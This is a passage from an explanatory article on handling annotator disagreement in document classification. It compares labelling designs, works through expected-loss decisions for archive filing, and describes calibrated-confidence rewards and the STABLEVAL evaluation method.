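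| Soft labels, supervised | Several labels per page | The same shares | Gives no training in reasoning |
| Set of accepted labels | Several opinions per page and a rule for inclusion | Which labels to avoid | Doesn't distinguish common from rare views |
| Abstention | Unmerged labels, as for a stated distribution | When the leading label has enough support | The model may abstain on everything |
| Named standard | Written rules and labels for each standard | How to apply each set of rules | Depends on somebody knowing the rules |
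| Checked features | Several simple facts per page | What the page contains | Leaves the category itself undecided |
| Judge panel | A rubric for each task and human checks of the judges | What the judges agree on | Judges can share the same bias |

A team can combine some of these designs. For the tobacco documents, features and a stated distribution would work well together, because the features explain why the annotators disagreed. Where an archive has written rules, naming them takes less work than collecting more opinions and gives a clearer result.

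### When an application needs one answer

If a filing system has room for only one label, someone can choose it after training, using a decision rule that sets a penalty for each kind of mistake. Suppose the penalty is 1 for every misfiled page, and the shares for the press release are 55% presentation, 35% news article and 10% advertisement. The expected penalty is then 0.45 for filing it as a presentation, 0.65 for news article and 0.90 for advertisement. "Presentation" is the best choice, as it is under an exact-match reward.

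Now suppose the archive serves historians of journalism, and hiding a news article from them carries a loss of 3. Filing the page as a presentation then has an expected loss of 3 × 0.35 + 0.10 = 1.15, while filing it as a news article still has an expected loss of 0.65. If having an archivist review the page carries a loss of 0.50, review is better than either. A model trained to answer "presentation" with near certainty can't be used for this calculation, because it no longer gives the 35% probability that the page is a news article.

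On a disputed page, where neither label is necessarily wrong, the cost is the trouble caused to people who would have looked under the other label. Much of that trouble disappears if the catalogue can list the page under both.

Damani and colleagues' reward trains a model for many such decisions at once. Suppose a user accepts an answer only when its stated confidence is above a threshold t. An accepted answer scores 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong, and a rejected answer scores 0. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer with confidence c scores c − c²/2 and a wrong one scores −c²/2, exactly half of the rewards in their method. A developer who doesn't yet know how serious mistakes will be can therefore train for calibrated confidence and set the threshold later, as long as the confidence stays accurate on users' documents.

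Developers also need to test such a model on more than majority labels. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) points out that when one vote decides an item, removing one annotator can change the majority label and even the ranking of systems. Its method gives each item partial credit according to the estimated probability that a response was correct, which made rankings more stable. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it still assumes a hidden correct rating. For a model that predicts how annotators divide, a more direct test is to collect labels from new annotators and score the model's probabilities against each label with the Brier rule.
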